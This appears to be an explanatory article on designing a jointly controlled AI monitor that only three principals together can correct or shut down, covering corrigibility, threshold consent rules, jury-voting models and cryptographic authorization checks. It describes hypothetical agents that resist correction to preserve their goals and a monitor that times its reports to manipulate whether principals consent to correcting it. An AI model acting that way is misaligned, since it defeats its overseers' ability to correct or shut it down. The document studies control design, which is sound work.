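# Designing an AI system that only all of its principals together can modify or shut down

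## What a jointly controlled AI is and what it must do

A jointly controlled AI system is one that several parties build together and that only all of them acting together can change or shut down. In AI safety, a party that a system takes instructions from is called a *principal*. Much of the theory about keeping AI systems under human control assumes a single principal, or a team of programmers who agree with one another. Joint control is for principals, such as rival companies or governments, who want the system because they do not trust one another. Nobody appears to have built such a system. Some of its parts already exist in cryptography and in the rules of voting bodies, but others, above all the system's own motives, are still limited to theory and early experiments.

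Suppose three principals, A, B and C, are states with large AI industries. Each fears that the others will train ever stronger models in a race that nobody wants, so they agree that no single training run may use more than a fixed amount of computation. All three intend to keep the agreement when they sign it, but any of them may later want to break it. A may fall behind, B may come to suspect C of cheating, and C may elect a government that never liked the deal. They therefore build a shared system to monitor the limit. It reads power meters and chip logs in the data centres of all three, judges whether anybody is training above the limit, and sends its findings to A, B and C at the same time. A simple meter would not be enough, because somebody could hide a large run by splitting it up or passing it off as a weather simulation.

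### Too easy to correct, or impossible to correct

Suppose that A can correct the system alone. If A decides to exceed the limit, it can order the system to leave one data centre out of its readings, and the system will obey. B and C can foresee this when they sign. They can then trust a finding that A is within the limit about as much as A's own word, since A could have dictated it. Giving B and C the same power would be fair, but then the system would bind nobody. A public log of every change would help a little by letting B and C see that they had lost their monitor, but it would not restore it.

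Making the system impossible for anyone to correct would also make its builders' mistakes permanent. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) argues that the more complex a system's goals become, the less likely programmers are to specify them perfectly at the first attempt. It describes an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used genetic algorithms to evolve a design for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One design used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and picked up oscillations from computers nearby. It met the specification as written but was useless as an oscillator. The monitor of A, B and C could go wrong in more ordinary ways. For example, if B installed a new kind of chip, the monitor might misread its logs and report a breach every night, and the three principals would be unable to fix the mistake even though they could all see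 it.

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) describes the same danger on the largest scale. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It argues that people could use such AI to preserve a detailed specification of values and build institutions that competently pursue them for at least millions of years. Digital error correction would keep the specification intact, and copies in many places would protect it from local accidents. If most of the world's economic and military powers jointly set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, almost nothing could dislodge it. The paper considers this a possible existential risk if the values are badly chosen and too rigid.

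These claims are about what is feasible, and they assume that someone first learns how to reliably give AI systems the intended goals. A monitor of training runs also has a much more limited role than a world institution. But the same mechanism applies to both, because protections against tampering preserve bad rules just as well as good ones. The better A, B and C protect their system from one another, the harder it becomes to correct their own mistakes in it.

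The same document briefly describes a middle option, in which an institution's values could depend on certain people's decisions but be stable against everything else. For the monitor, those people are A, B and C, and all three must make the decision together.

### Corrigibility for one principal and for three

A sealed system lacks *corrigibility*. Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they hold that engineers must build this property in deliberately. An agent that maximises the expected value of a utility function U, which gives each outcome a score, usually has an incentive to keep its goal, because U usually scores higher if the agent goes on maximising it. The incentive remains even if the agent works out that its programmers meant to give it a different goal, U\*, because switching to U\* scores badly by U. An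 agent can therefore resist correction because of a simple mistake in its goal, without any malice.

Their definition has four conditions:

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive the programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
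4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new subsystems, and it creates only new agents that are corrigible too.

In the 2015 paper, "the programmers" are always a single party. Replacing them with A, B and C extends the definition beyond that paper and changes its substance as well as its wording. A *joint instruction* is one that every principal has consented to, and a *partial instruction* is one that at least one but not all of the principals have consented to.

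A jointly controlled AI must accept correction from all its principals together and decline it from only some of them. If A, B and C together order the monitor to shut down, it must shut down and help them do it cleanly. If A alone gives the order, it must decline. The single-party definition never requires an agent to decline a correction, and Soares and colleagues are wary of any design that pits an agent against the people who made it. The safest reading of "decline" is therefore that the monitor does not carry out A's order and tells B and C that A gave it. It does not hide copies of itself or lock A's engineers out of the building. If A cuts the power in its own data centre, the readings from there stop, B and C notice, and the monitor does nothing about it. The main barrier to a partial instruction is the *authorization check*, the software and hardware that verify consent before a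 change or shutdown takes effect. The system's own part should stay small because an AI with the means and the disposition to fight off one principal has most of what it would need to fight off all three.

Honesty is harder to define with three listeners, because an agent can set A against B without saying anything false, by telling A something true and keeping it from B. The group version of the second condition has to cover this, most naturally by requiring the monitor to give all three the same account of its own state and its findings at the same time. It cannot require the monitor to share everything, because the monitor will see things about A's chips that A has every right to keep from B, and it would not last a year if it passed them on.

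When the authorization check needs repair, the monitor has to report the fault to all three principals at once. If a fault let any one principal's approval pass for the approval of all, and the monitor told only A, then A alone would know how to control the system without the others' consent. The monitor should treat the opposite fault, in which the check rejects even a genuine joint instruction, as equally serious. People who worry about cheating may overlook this second fault because nothing visibly goes wrong until they need to make a correction.

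The condition on new subsystems carries over most directly. The same three principals must control anything the monitor builds or copies, under the same rule. A helper program in A's data centre that only A controls would breach this condition, as would a successor that nobody controls.

All of this describes how the system should behave, but not how to build it. Soares and colleagues tried several ways of writing a utility function that would make an agent with a shutdown button behave corrigibly, found that none met all their demands, and left the problem "wide-open". Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, has since claimed the first complete formal solution for the off-switch game, a simplified model in which a machine can either let a person turn it off or stop them from doing so.

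### Where the idea came from

The idea of an AI that the parties to an agreement can override only unanimously came up in comment threads on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where AI safety researchers post and debate drafts.

Paul Christiano used the word "corrigibility" in the broadest sense he could in his post *Corrigibility* (10 June 2017), which shares its title with the 2015 paper. He credited the concept to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote that paper, and the name to Robert Miles. For Christiano, a corrigible system helps its operator find and fix mistakes, stay informed, make better decisions, and acquire resources and keep effective control of them. He did not think this needed special machinery, because a system that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences will turn off when the overseer presses the button, as the overseer prefers. He also argued that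 corrigibility tolerates small errors. Even a system with only a rough idea of the overseer's preferences can tell that the overseer would want that idea to be more accurate, so small errors tend to shrink as the system improves itself or builds successors.

The account has a gap when there are three overseers. If A wants the monitor off while B and C want it on, "what the overseer prefers" is undefined without a rule for combining their preferences. The system's tolerance for early errors may not extend to errors about that rule. A system that wrongly treats A as its only overseer would refine its picture of what A wants, and A would be content to let it. So the builders probably have to get the consent rule right from the outset and then protect it, rather than leave the system to learn it roughly and improve.

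A commenter under Christiano's post raised a different difficulty, about the operator's control over resources. AI systems might cooperate with one another better than people do, because they can be more transparent. But if humans stay in control and can override any commitment their AI makes, no AI can trust another further than it trusts that AI's user, so corrigibility would cancel the gain from transparency.

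The reply conceded much of this. It said that a "treaty AI" that enforces an agreement between two agents could not be corrigible by either of them, and that this is a big reason why such a system seems "a bit scary". It suggested that a judiciary might correct the treaty AI instead. Courts are too slow and expensive to enforce an agreement day by day, but the AI would do that, and the court would only correct the AI. The reply acknowledged the weakness in this proposal, which is that somebody has to construct the judiciary, and doing so raises the same questions. If A, B and C must agree on appointing and removing the judges, they still need everyone's consent, though indirectly. If they need not agree, a fourth party has acquired power over all of them. A judiciary can help when principals disagree, but they still have to choose a consent rule.

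Another proposal in the thread separates the question of whether people can delegate effectively to an AI from the question of whether they can use AI to make binding commitments. If a person can bind herself by any mechanism, she can do so first and then delegate to an ordinary corrigible AI, which will obey a person who is already bound. This is logically sound, and it may be enough for a company under a working legal system. It helps A, B and C less, since they wanted the monitor because no court could hold A to the limit. The division shows where the difficulty lies, but parties like these cannot bind themselves before delegating, because the AI is their binding mechanism.

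The other thread is more recent. In "April 15, 2040", a short story that Nisan posted on 4 May 2021, an AI assistant explains to its user that it can sign an agreement only by committing never to break it, even if the user orders it to. A commenter objected that an AI that starts out corrigible would have to give up its corrigibility to make such a deal. Someone replied that they were very nervous about any exception to the assistant's corrigibility, and suggested two alternatives. The first was to put the resources in escrow, in a dumb box that nobody can override and that releases them under certain conditions. The second was to let the AI make commitments that last only as long as a single action, such as a purchase. Somebody then asked whether these would be enough for such AIs to stay competitive.

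Neither would be enough for the monitor. Escrow suits conditions that a simple device can check, such as the arrival of a payment by a certain date, but such a device can't check whether a data centre is secretly training a large model. A, B and C could well put money in escrow as a penalty for breaches, but they would still need somebody to establish that a breach had occurred. Commitments that last a moment are too short, because the limit has to hold for years.

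Another suggestion was an AI that obeys its user except when ordered to break the law. One worry was that this exception gives a great deal of power to whoever writes the law. Another was that a user might trick the AI into believing it was in a country with different laws. The second worry applies to any system whose obedience depends on a fact about the world, because somebody has a reason to fake that fact. This includes a jointly controlled AI, whose obedience depends on whether all three principals have consented.

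A commenter then made the proposal that matters most for joint control, which was to keep the AI corrigible but require all the human parties to the agreement to consent to any override. The commenter argued that what matters about corrigibility is the ability to correct catastrophic errors. This assumes that everyone will want to correct a catastrophic error, which is true when the error hurts all the parties. If the monitor starts to disrupt the power supply of all three countries, they should all consent quickly to an override. But some errors benefit one party at the others' expense. If the monitor has a blind spot that happens to cover A's largest data centre, that is a disaster for B and C but helps A, so A may never consent to the repair. The proposal thus gives up part of what ordinary corrigibility offers in exchange for binding commitments, and how good the exchange is depends on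 how many of the system's likely errors are of this second kind.

A commenter in the thread also asked how anyone would prove compliance and where the aligned AI was supposed to come from. One answer was to make the source code available, but nobody worked out a procedure.

### The three requirements

The restated conditions and the proposal from the second thread boil down to three demands on the shared system:

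1. No partial instruction succeeds.
2. Every joint instruction succeeds.
3. The system does not influence which of the two it receives.

A little notation makes the first two exact. Let *m* be a proposed change to the monitor, with shutdown counted as a change. Let *c*<sub>A</sub>(*m*) be 1 if A consents to *m* and 0 if A does not, and likewise for B and C. Then *m* should take effect exactly when

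*c*<sub>A</sub>(*m*) · *c*<sub>B</sub>(*m*) · *c*<sub>C</sub>(*m*) = 1.

A single refusal makes the product 0. The product is also 0 when nobody has consented, so the rule keeps out thieves and stops the monitor from rewriting itself on its own initiative.

Either demand is easy to meet alone. A computer sealed in concrete never carries out a partial instruction, but it can't carry out a joint one either. An ordinary corrigible assistant carries out every joint instruction, but also every order that A gives alone. In practice the two demands conflict, because each extra proof of consent makes C's approval harder for A to forge but also makes C's real approval more likely to fail to reach the system.

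The demand about influence is needed because a system could fully meet the other two demands and still be impossible to correct. For example, a monitor might be ready to obey a joint instruction at once, but time its reports so that C is always a little too suspicious of A to sign anything. The joint instruction would then never arrive, and the monitor would not have disobeyed any order.

"Does not influence" has to exclude the system's choosing an action *because of* its effect on who will consent. One way to put this is that the monitor should choose the same reports, at the same times, as it would if those reports had no bearing on whether anyone corrected it. The requirement cannot exclude every effect on the principals, because the monitor exists to inform them, and its reports will change what they want. If it reports that it has been misreading B's new chips, a joint instruction to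 fix it becomes more likely, as it should. Soares and colleagues noticed the converse case, in which an agent takes extra trouble to make sure that a new subagent is corrigible. This may reassure the programmers and make them less likely to press the shutdown button, even though the agent has not manipulated anybody.

This is the least settled of the three demands. An observer can check fairly easily whether an order took effect, but it is much harder to see why a system chose its words, and the line between honest persuasion and manipulation is unclear even between people. In a comment on Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), Christiano conceded that if there is a useful concept like corrigibility, nobody had yet defined it precisely, and that no known training method could be trusted to produce it.

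### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

Joint control is easy to confuse with a proposal in the legal article *Treaty-Following AI*. The article suggests that states design their own AI agents to follow instructions loyally, except when an instruction would make them violate a particular treaty, which it calls an AI-guiding treaty. These agents would mostly have other jobs, such as logistics, intelligence or economic planning, and would read the treaty only to keep their own conduct within it. The article argues that if the technical and legal problems can be solved, states would gain a verifiable commitment mechanism that carries itself out.

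Under that scheme, A, B and C would share only the text of the treaty, and each would run its own agents. Each state's agents would refuse to start a training run above the limit. If A's agents misbehaved, A could repair them quickly because it wouldn't need anyone's permission. But unless something else prevented it, A could also retrain them alone to ignore the treaty, so B and C would need a way to know which version A was running. The article lists intrusive monitoring among the main obstacles to agreements on advanced AI. Agents that comply by design might reduce the need for it, since nobody would have to watch everything they do. Somebody would still have to confirm that they are the agents A promised to use, and a monitor jointly controlled by all three states could do this.

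## Deciding which changes need everyone's consent

Multiplying the three consents together treats every change to the monitor alike, so turning it off for an afternoon requires the same three signatures as replacing the model inside it. A, B and C could accept that for simplicity, but one rule is unlikely to suit every change, because some do great harm if wrongly approved and others if made too late.

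The alternative is a *threshold rule*, written k-of-n, under which any k of the n principals can authorize an act. With three principals, 3-of-3 is unanimity. The principals have to choose a threshold for at least eight acts. One concerns the monitor's *weights*, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds. Another concerns its written instructions, which it reads before it starts work. A third concerns the *key share* that each principal signs with, which is one part of a secret that is useful only when enough parts are combined. A successor is any system that takes over the monitor's job.

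| Act | Any one can authorize it | Any two can authorize it | All three must authorize it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | A can stop the monitor just before it catches A | One nervous or guilty principal cannot stop it alone | A can keep a malfunctioning monitor running |
| Permanent shutdown | A can end all monitoring | B and C can end it against A's wishes | A principal that profits from a fault can keep the monitor on indefinitely |
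| Change of weights | A can retrain it to overlook A | B and C can retrain it to overlook them both | No principal loses its protection without signing, but repairs are slow |
| Change of written instructions | A can exempt its own data centre within minutes | Routine updates are quick, but B and C can turn the monitor against A | Every new type of chip may need three signatures |
| Replacement of a key share | A can take over the other two shares and sign for everybody | B and C can take over A's share and sign for A | A principal that has lost its share cannot sign for a new one |
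| Admission of a principal | A can bring in an ally | B and C can bring in an ally over A's objection | One refusal keeps a newcomer out |
| Exit of a principal | A can leave just before a finding against it | B and C can expel A | A can neither leave freely nor be expelled |
| Creation of a successor | A can install a monitor that only A controls | B and C can install one that leaves A out | An outdated monitor stays until everybody signs |

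Unanimity seems right for changes to the weights, because a bad change could give one side control of the monitor without the others noticing. It works less well for replacing key shares. If A loses its share under a strict 3-of-3 rule, nobody can ever authorize anything again, including a replacement for that share. One solution is to let B and C replace it after a public delay of, say, thirty days, during which A can cancel the replacement by signing with the old share if it still has it. This handles loss better than theft, because a thief who has stolen the share could also cancel every replacement.

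### Who can stop the system and who can keep it running

Requiring unanimity protects the default, which is whatever the system does while no joint instruction has arrived. If all three principals must agree to stop the monitor, A can keep it running by refusing to sign. If all three must instead agree to let it run, for instance by renewing its permission every morning, A can stop it by refusing to sign. A rule that everyone must consent is therefore incomplete until the principals have also said what happens when someone doesn't.

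One draft treaty uses both versions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes that the United States and China lead a ban on developing AI clever enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An Executive Council, which at first has only those two countries as members, governs the agreement. Proposals fail without consensus, so either country can keep the existing rules in force. But a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ computing operations can start only after inspectors from both countries have approved it in writing at the site, so either country can keep the machines idle. The difference makes sense if unapproved training is the main danger, as Scher and colleagues believe.

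The draft's rule for surprise inspections is harder to defend. A party can request an inspection of a suspected site, but the Council must approve it by consensus. As the text reads, a Council member could block an inspection of its own territory, and on a two-member Council, each member is the one the other is most likely to suspect. The draft partly compensates by having both countries run their own verification with their intelligence services, and by requiring the agreement's technical body to give them everything it learns. A, B and C would have fewer other ways to check compliance if they relied mainly on their monitor.

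A unilateral stop would be most useful to a principal about to be caught. Suppose A has been training above the limit for a week and knows the monitor will read its chip logs on Friday. On Thursday A stops the monitor and says it has found a security flaw. B and C cannot easily check this, because they would have used the monitor to do so. By the time they have examined the alleged flaw and agreed to restart the monitor, A has finished its training run and altered the logs.

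B and C would at least know who had stopped the monitor, and they would be suspicious. But an honest principal that had found a real flaw would also stop it, so A could claim to have found one. The more often honest principals use the stop, the more plausible that claim becomes.

The remedy is probably to keep the stop short and continue collecting evidence during it. A could be allowed to suspend the monitor's judgements and reports for a day, while sealed recorders kept storing the meter readings for the monitor to examine afterwards. Scher and colleagues use a similar arrangement for urgent rule changes. The head of their technical body can change certain limits at once if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both governments approve it through the Council. Repeated pauses would also need a limit, since A could otherwise use them to keep the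 monitor shut down indefinitely.

This default suits a monitor, which does little harm if it stops reporting for a day. A shared system that ran a power grid might do more damage by stopping suddenly than by continuing with a fault, so its principals would want a different default.

### Forging consent and blocking it

Under a k-of-n rule, an attacker needs k approvals, obtained by theft, bribery or deceit, to push through an illegitimate change, and n − k + 1 refusals to block a legitimate one. Raising k by one therefore means that forging consent takes one more principal and blocking it takes one fewer. Unanimity makes consent hardest to forge, because the attacker needs every principal's approval, but it also lets any single principal block a legitimate change.

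Designers of distributed ledgers, the shared transaction records behind cryptocurrencies, face a similar trade-off. In *Optimal Flexible Consensus and its Application to Ethereum*, Neu, Sridhar and colleagues study networks in which many computers vote on the order of transactions. They distinguish *safety* (users' records never contradict one another) from *liveness* (every valid transaction eventually gets recorded). A user who insists on votes from every computer keeps safety however many computers are corrupt, but loses liveness if even one refuses to vote. Users who make large payments may prefer this, while others can settle for fewer votes. A, B and C could likewise require more signatures for dangerous acts than for routine ones.

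The ledger problem differs slightly because two groups of voters can create contradictory records by approving different things. The monitor can receive contradictory orders in the same way. If any one principal can give orders, A can order a stop while B orders a restart, and both orders are valid. Among n principals, any two groups of k share at least 2k − n members, so under a 2-of-3 rule at least one principal would have to sign both contradictory orders.

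Neu and colleagues also argue that liveness is relatively easy to restore, since the operators can remove the computers that are blocking transactions, whereas a contradiction does its damage as soon as it occurs. This argument does not apply well to joint control, where it would otherwise be a strong reason to prefer unanimity. Removing an obstructive principal under a unanimous rule requires that principal's own signature, and delaying the shutdown of a dangerous machine is itself harmful.

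To compare how often each rule blocks a needed shutdown or allows an unneeded one, suppose that each of the three principals independently consents to a needed shutdown with probability 0.9 and wrongly orders an unneeded one with probability 0.05. These are illustrative figures, not measurements. Under 2-of-3, a needed shutdown succeeds if all three consent or exactly two do, which has probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972. The other entries are calculated the same way.

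| Rule | Principals needed to forge | Principals needed to block | Needed shutdown succeeds | Wrong shutdown succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 1 | 3 | 99.9% | 14.3% |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 97.2% | 0.73% |
| All three | 3 | 1 | 72.9% | 0.0125% |

Requiring unanimity instead of 2-of-3 prevents about 0.7 wrong shutdowns in every hundred occasions when the system should stay on, but it misses about 24 more needed shutdowns in every hundred occasions when it should be shut down. If both kinds of occasion are equally common, unanimity is better only when a wrong shutdown is more than about 34 times as harmful as a missed one. That seems unlikely for the monitor, because a wrong shutdown means some weeks without readings, while a missed one may mean false accusations every night between states that already distrust one another. Under the same assumption, letting any one principal order a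 shutdown is better than 2-of-3 only if a missed shutdown is more than about five times as harmful as a wrong one. Between those limits, 2-of-3 does best.

The balance is different for changes to the weights. A wrong change could let two principals cheat unseen for years, while a missed improvement often means only that the monitor stays a little less accurate. A factor of 34 is quite plausible there. So A, B and C could reasonably require unanimity for changing the monitor and only two signatures for switching it off, although B and C could then end monitoring without A. If A could not accept that, it would have to accept that fewer needed shutdowns would happen.

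The independence assumption makes unanimity look more resistant to error than it is. The three principals read many of the same reports, so one convincing forgery could fool them all. If that happened on one occasion in a hundred, the rate of wrong shutdowns under unanimity would be at least 1%, about 80 times the figure in the table. Shared evidence also makes the principals more likely to agree on a needed shutdown. If they always decided alike, every rule would allow 90% of needed shutdowns and 5% of wrong ones, so the choice of threshold would make no difference.

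Conflicting interests, by contrast, make unanimous consent less likely. When the monitor has a blind spot over A's largest data centre, A's chance of consenting to a shutdown may be close to zero. Unanimity then almost always fails, while 2-of-3 still succeeds 81% of the time if B and C each consent with probability 0.9. The 72.9% in the table is therefore probably too low for faults that plainly hurt everybody and much too high for faults that one principal likes.

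### Strategic voting under unanimity

These percentages also assume that a principal is equally likely to consent whatever the rule. Research on juries gives good reasons to doubt this. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models jurors who vote strategically, taking into account when their vote would matter. In the model, requiring unanimity can produce high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, although many people expect it to protect the innocent while acquitting more of the guilty. Under this rule, the chance of convicting an innocent defendant can even rise as the jury grows.

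Under unanimity, a juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others have voted to convict. A juror who thinks the defendant is innocent can reason that, if her vote matters, everyone else must have seen signs of guilt. She may then vote to convict despite her own evidence.

The same reasoning applies to A, B and C, with shutdown in place of conviction. Suppose that the monitor is as likely to be faulty as sound, and that each principal runs a private test that is right three times in four. A's test finds no fault, but A's refusal matters only if B and C have both signed. If B and C sign only when their own tests show a fault, then when both have signed, two of the three tests show a fault and the probability of a fault is 3/4, so A should sign despite its own test result.

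But B and C can reason in the same way, and then their signatures tell A less. Suppose that all three think a wrong shutdown exactly as bad as a missed one, and let *s* be the probability that a principal whose test finds no fault signs anyway. The principals settle into a stable pattern when a principal with such a test gains nothing by switching between signing and refusing. A's test counts three to one against a fault, so the two other signatures must together count three to one in favour, which means √3 to one each:

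(0.75 + 0.25*s*) / (0.25 + 0.75*s*) = √3

This gives *s* ≈ 0.30. If everyone followed their own test, unanimity would shut down a sound monitor 1.6% of the time and a faulty one 42.2% of the time. With strategic voting, these figures rise to 10.8% and 56.3%. Under 2-of-3, following one's own test is already the best strategy in this example, and the figures are 15.6% and 84.4%. Unanimity therefore still causes fewer wrong shutdowns than 2-of-3, but strategic voting removes most of that advantage, and unanimity remains far worse at shutting down a faulty monitor.

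Real people do some of this. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) had groups of three or six people vote under majority or unanimity rule, with or without a discussion beforehand. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their private information pointed to innocence. The model explained individual votes well but predicted group decisions less well. These results are a reason to take the mechanism seriously but to be more careful with the model's exact percentages, including the ones above.

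The main reply is that real jurors talk to each other. In *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, Coughlan (2000) added communication among jurors and the possibility of a mistrial to the model. He showed that with either one, honest voting is an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and unanimity then makes fewer errors than any other rule. In an equilibrium, no juror gains by being the only one to vote differently.

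A mistrial helps because disagreement no longer counts as acquittal. A juror's vote then matters whether the others all favour acquittal or all favour conviction, so she can't infer guilt just because her vote matters. The monitor has no close equivalent, because it is either on or off while A, B and C argue, whereas a hung jury leaves the defendant neither convicted nor acquitted. They could agree to hold a fresh investigation after every split vote, but the default would still favour one side until the investigation finished.

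Communication carries over more easily, but only under a condition. In Coughlan's version, jurors hold a straw poll before they vote, and Gerardi and Yariv (2006) report in *Deliberative Voting* that the jurors reveal their information truthfully if and only if their preferences are close enough. A, B and C may well meet that condition when the monitor is disrupting power supplies in all three countries, but they are unlikely to when its fault is a blind spot that helps A. Communication therefore makes unanimity workable mainly for faults on which the principals would have agreed fairly soon anyway.

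Gerardi and Yariv go further by letting jurors communicate in any way before voting, then comparing the outcomes that each voting threshold can produce in equilibrium. Every threshold short of unanimity can produce the same set of outcomes. The jurors can agree on a verdict in discussion and then all vote for it, and nobody gains by voting differently because one dissenting vote doesn't change the result. Unanimity can produce only a smaller set of outcomes, because any juror who dislikes the agreed verdict can block it.

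Gerardi and Yariv do not show that the outcomes lost under unanimity are always good or always bad. A might be glad that B and C can't bind it by agreeing between themselves. The stronger versions of Gerardi and Yariv's result also exclude blind partisans, jurors who want one verdict whatever the evidence, and they point out that American courts try to screen such people out. Nobody can screen the principals of a shared system that way, because nobody would build the system until those principals had signed.

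*Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2006) shows that a unanimity rule can support full sharing of information in debate only if, in effect, all members know that their preferences are always identical. Principals who build a monitor because they distrust one another almost certainly don't meet this condition.

All of these models concern voters' private information. A monitor that gives A, B and C the same evidence at the same time leaves them with less private information, and so less reason to vote strategically. This helps least when the monitor itself is under suspicion, because the principals then have to rely on their own tests and spies. They could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance on a joint test of the monitor, run on equipment that all three had inspected, and by publishing the raw results before anyone voted.

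### Changing the rule itself

The principals will eventually want to change the thresholds. Suppose that changing the weights takes three signatures, but amending the rule that sets this threshold takes only two. B and C can then lower the threshold to two and change the weights without A, so in effect the weights only ever had the protection of two signatures. In general, an act is only as well protected as the easiest route to it. If B and C can replace A's key share, they can forge unanimity. If A can admit new principals alone and any two signatures can shut the monitor down, A can admit an ally and the two of them can shut it down.

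The amending threshold therefore has to be at least as high as the highest threshold it could lower. It should also apply to amendments that make a rule stricter. For example, if shutdown takes two signatures, B and C could vote to raise this to three while a fault suits them both. If C later changes its mind, it and A can no longer switch off the monitor, because B can refuse.

In *flexHEG*, a talk about chips that would enforce agreed limits on computation, Dalrymple (2025) asks for a similar amending rule. The policies on the chips should be quick to update, perhaps every ten minutes, so that governments could respond to an emergency. A quorum should also be able to change the quorum, so that a scheme begun by one country or a few could grow into a wider one without new hardware. The policies in force would have to be public, so chip owners could trust that nobody had a secret way to shut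 their chips down. For A, B and C, this means that even a principal that did not sign an amendment should see it before it takes effect.

Updating every ten minutes would suit an emergency pause, but not an amendment to the consent rule. An amendment could wait for weeks while all three governments studied it, and adopting it faster would mostly help someone who had just stolen the keys.

Dalrymple also wants updates to be able to restrict later updates irreversibly, so that parties can make credible commitments. Such restrictions could protect A even though unanimity already lets it veto any change it dislikes, because B and C might threaten A with sanctions until it signed, or A might elect a government that was careless about its secrets. If the three had permanently barred the monitor from reading the contents of anyone's models, no later signature could give the monitor that power, and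 B and C would gain little by threatening A to get its signature.

However, an irreversible restriction violates the second of the three requirements, that every joint instruction succeeds. The principals might later discover that they can't detect hidden training runs without looking inside the models. All three might then want to lift the ban, but their earlier joint instruction would prevent it. They can limit the damage by applying such restrictions only to what the monitor may do, and never to their own power to shut it down. In the worst case, they would then have to switch it off and pay for a new one. If they had permanently banned shutdown, they couldn't do this.

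MIRI's draft agreement is less rigid. According to its *Summary*, the technical body can update most definitions subject to a veto by either Council member, while fundamental changes need an amendment that the Council approves by consensus. A conference reviews the whole agreement every three years. A two-member Council has no equivalent of a 2-of-3 threshold, because it can only require consent from one member or both. Scher and colleagues nevertheless defend a small Council, arguing that an agreement is easier to modify when fewer parties have to agree. The earlier arithmetic supports them. If each member independently consents to a needed change with probability 0.9, two members pass it 81% of the time, three 73% and ten 35%.

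The draft also lets a country withdraw unilaterally after twelve months' notice. During that year the country has to cooperate, and the Council and the technical body can take steps to ensure that it does not keep the means to build superintelligence. A similar right of exit would make a veto less oppressive for A, B and C, because a principal that hated a rule it couldn't change could leave. They would have to settle the details before switching on the monitor. If A left a 3-of-3 system and took its key share with it, B and C could never correct the monitor again. The original rule would therefore need to lower the threshold to 2-of-2 when A's notice expires. Until then A would keep its vote, and the monitor would keep reading A's meters.

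## Building the check that enforces the consent rule

The threshold for each kind of change has little effect until a machine enforces it, which is what the authorization check does. Suppose the monitor has been misreading the logs of B's new chips, and engineers from all three countries have retrained it to read them correctly. Their repair changes the weights, so A, B and C must all sign it.

### One repair, from file to running system

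1. The engineers put the whole repair into one file, with the new weights, the code that loads them, a version number (say 15) and a date on which approval expires. If the principals approved only a description, such as "fix for B's new chips", somebody could install something else that fitted it.

2. Each principal computes the file's *hash*, a short number that a public formula derives from the contents. Changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same one. This stops anyone from swapping the file between review and installation.

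3. A, B and C each test the file on their own computers, because one shared demonstration would be easier to rig. Separate tests can still miss a flaw that somebody has hidden well.

4. Each principal signs the hash with a private key. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Governable AI*, describe a careful way to do this. An offline terminal, switched off between uses, sends the hash to a chip inside a USB key, and the chip returns a signature. The private key never leaves the chip, so a thief who breaks into A's office network can't copy it. The principals can send the signed file over any channel, since the check will detect tampering.

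5. The authorization check counts the signatures. In pseudocode by Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the check computes the hash itself and then takes the signatures one at a time. It skips signers who are not on its list and skips a second signature from the same signer, since otherwise A could sign three times. It tests the rest against the signers' public keys and accepts the file once it has k valid signatures, here three. This pseudocode alone would also accept a file that all three signed years ago, so A could bring back version 9, which had a blind spot over A's largest data centre. The check therefore needs rollback protection as well, which means that it stores the current version number and rejects anything older.

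6. The approved file waits for perhaps three days where all three principals can see it. If someone has stolen A's key, A can notice a signature it never gave and cancel. A joint order to shut down should skip the wait, because delay may be what does the harm.

7. Every site installs the file at the same agreed time. Otherwise B's site might run version 14 while C's ran version 15, and they would disagree about the same log. If version 15 turns out to be worse, the engineers can't simply put version 14 back, because the check rejects older numbers. They have to reissue the old weights as version 16 and collect three new signatures.

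8. Each site proves what it is running. This is *attestation*, cryptographic evidence of which software a piece of hardware is running. B sends a fresh random number to the machine in A's data centre. The machine returns the number together with the hash of its software, signed with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip, and B compares this hash with the one it approved. Without this step, A could sign the repair and quietly keep the old version.

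Attestation still requires B and C to trust somebody. It depends on a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a chip that shields code and data from the rest of the machine. *EnclaveX* (2026) explains that users of such hardware rely on the chip's vendor instead of the company that operates the computer. These environments began in ordinary processors and have spread to AI chips such as NVIDIA's H100. But *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for protecting AI systems, notes that commercial vendors do not design against physical attacks. This is a serious gap for B and C, because the machine they are worried about is in a building that A owns.

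### Counting signatures, combining them or splitting a secret

The pseudocode counts separate signatures, which is the simplest way to require everyone's consent. Each principal keeps its own private key, the check stores the three public keys, and the record shows who signed what. Ordinary signing hardware is enough. However, a stolen key remains usable until the principals replace it, and a thief who has all three private keys can approve anything.

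A, B and C could instead produce one combined signature. Each would hold a piece of a signing key that never exists whole in any one place, and the three would compute the signature together. The check would then need only one public key and would not have to count signatures.

Combined signatures may be hard to replace if they become insecure, however. Large quantum computers could break many of today's signature schemes, and the monitor's hardware might still be in use by then. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, 2026) considers this problem for companies that look after digital assets. Porechna reports that the standard replacements based on hash functions have no practical method for combining signatures, and that methods for lattice-based replacements are still at the research stage. With separate signatures, A could move to a new scheme by registering a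 new public key, and B and C could follow later.

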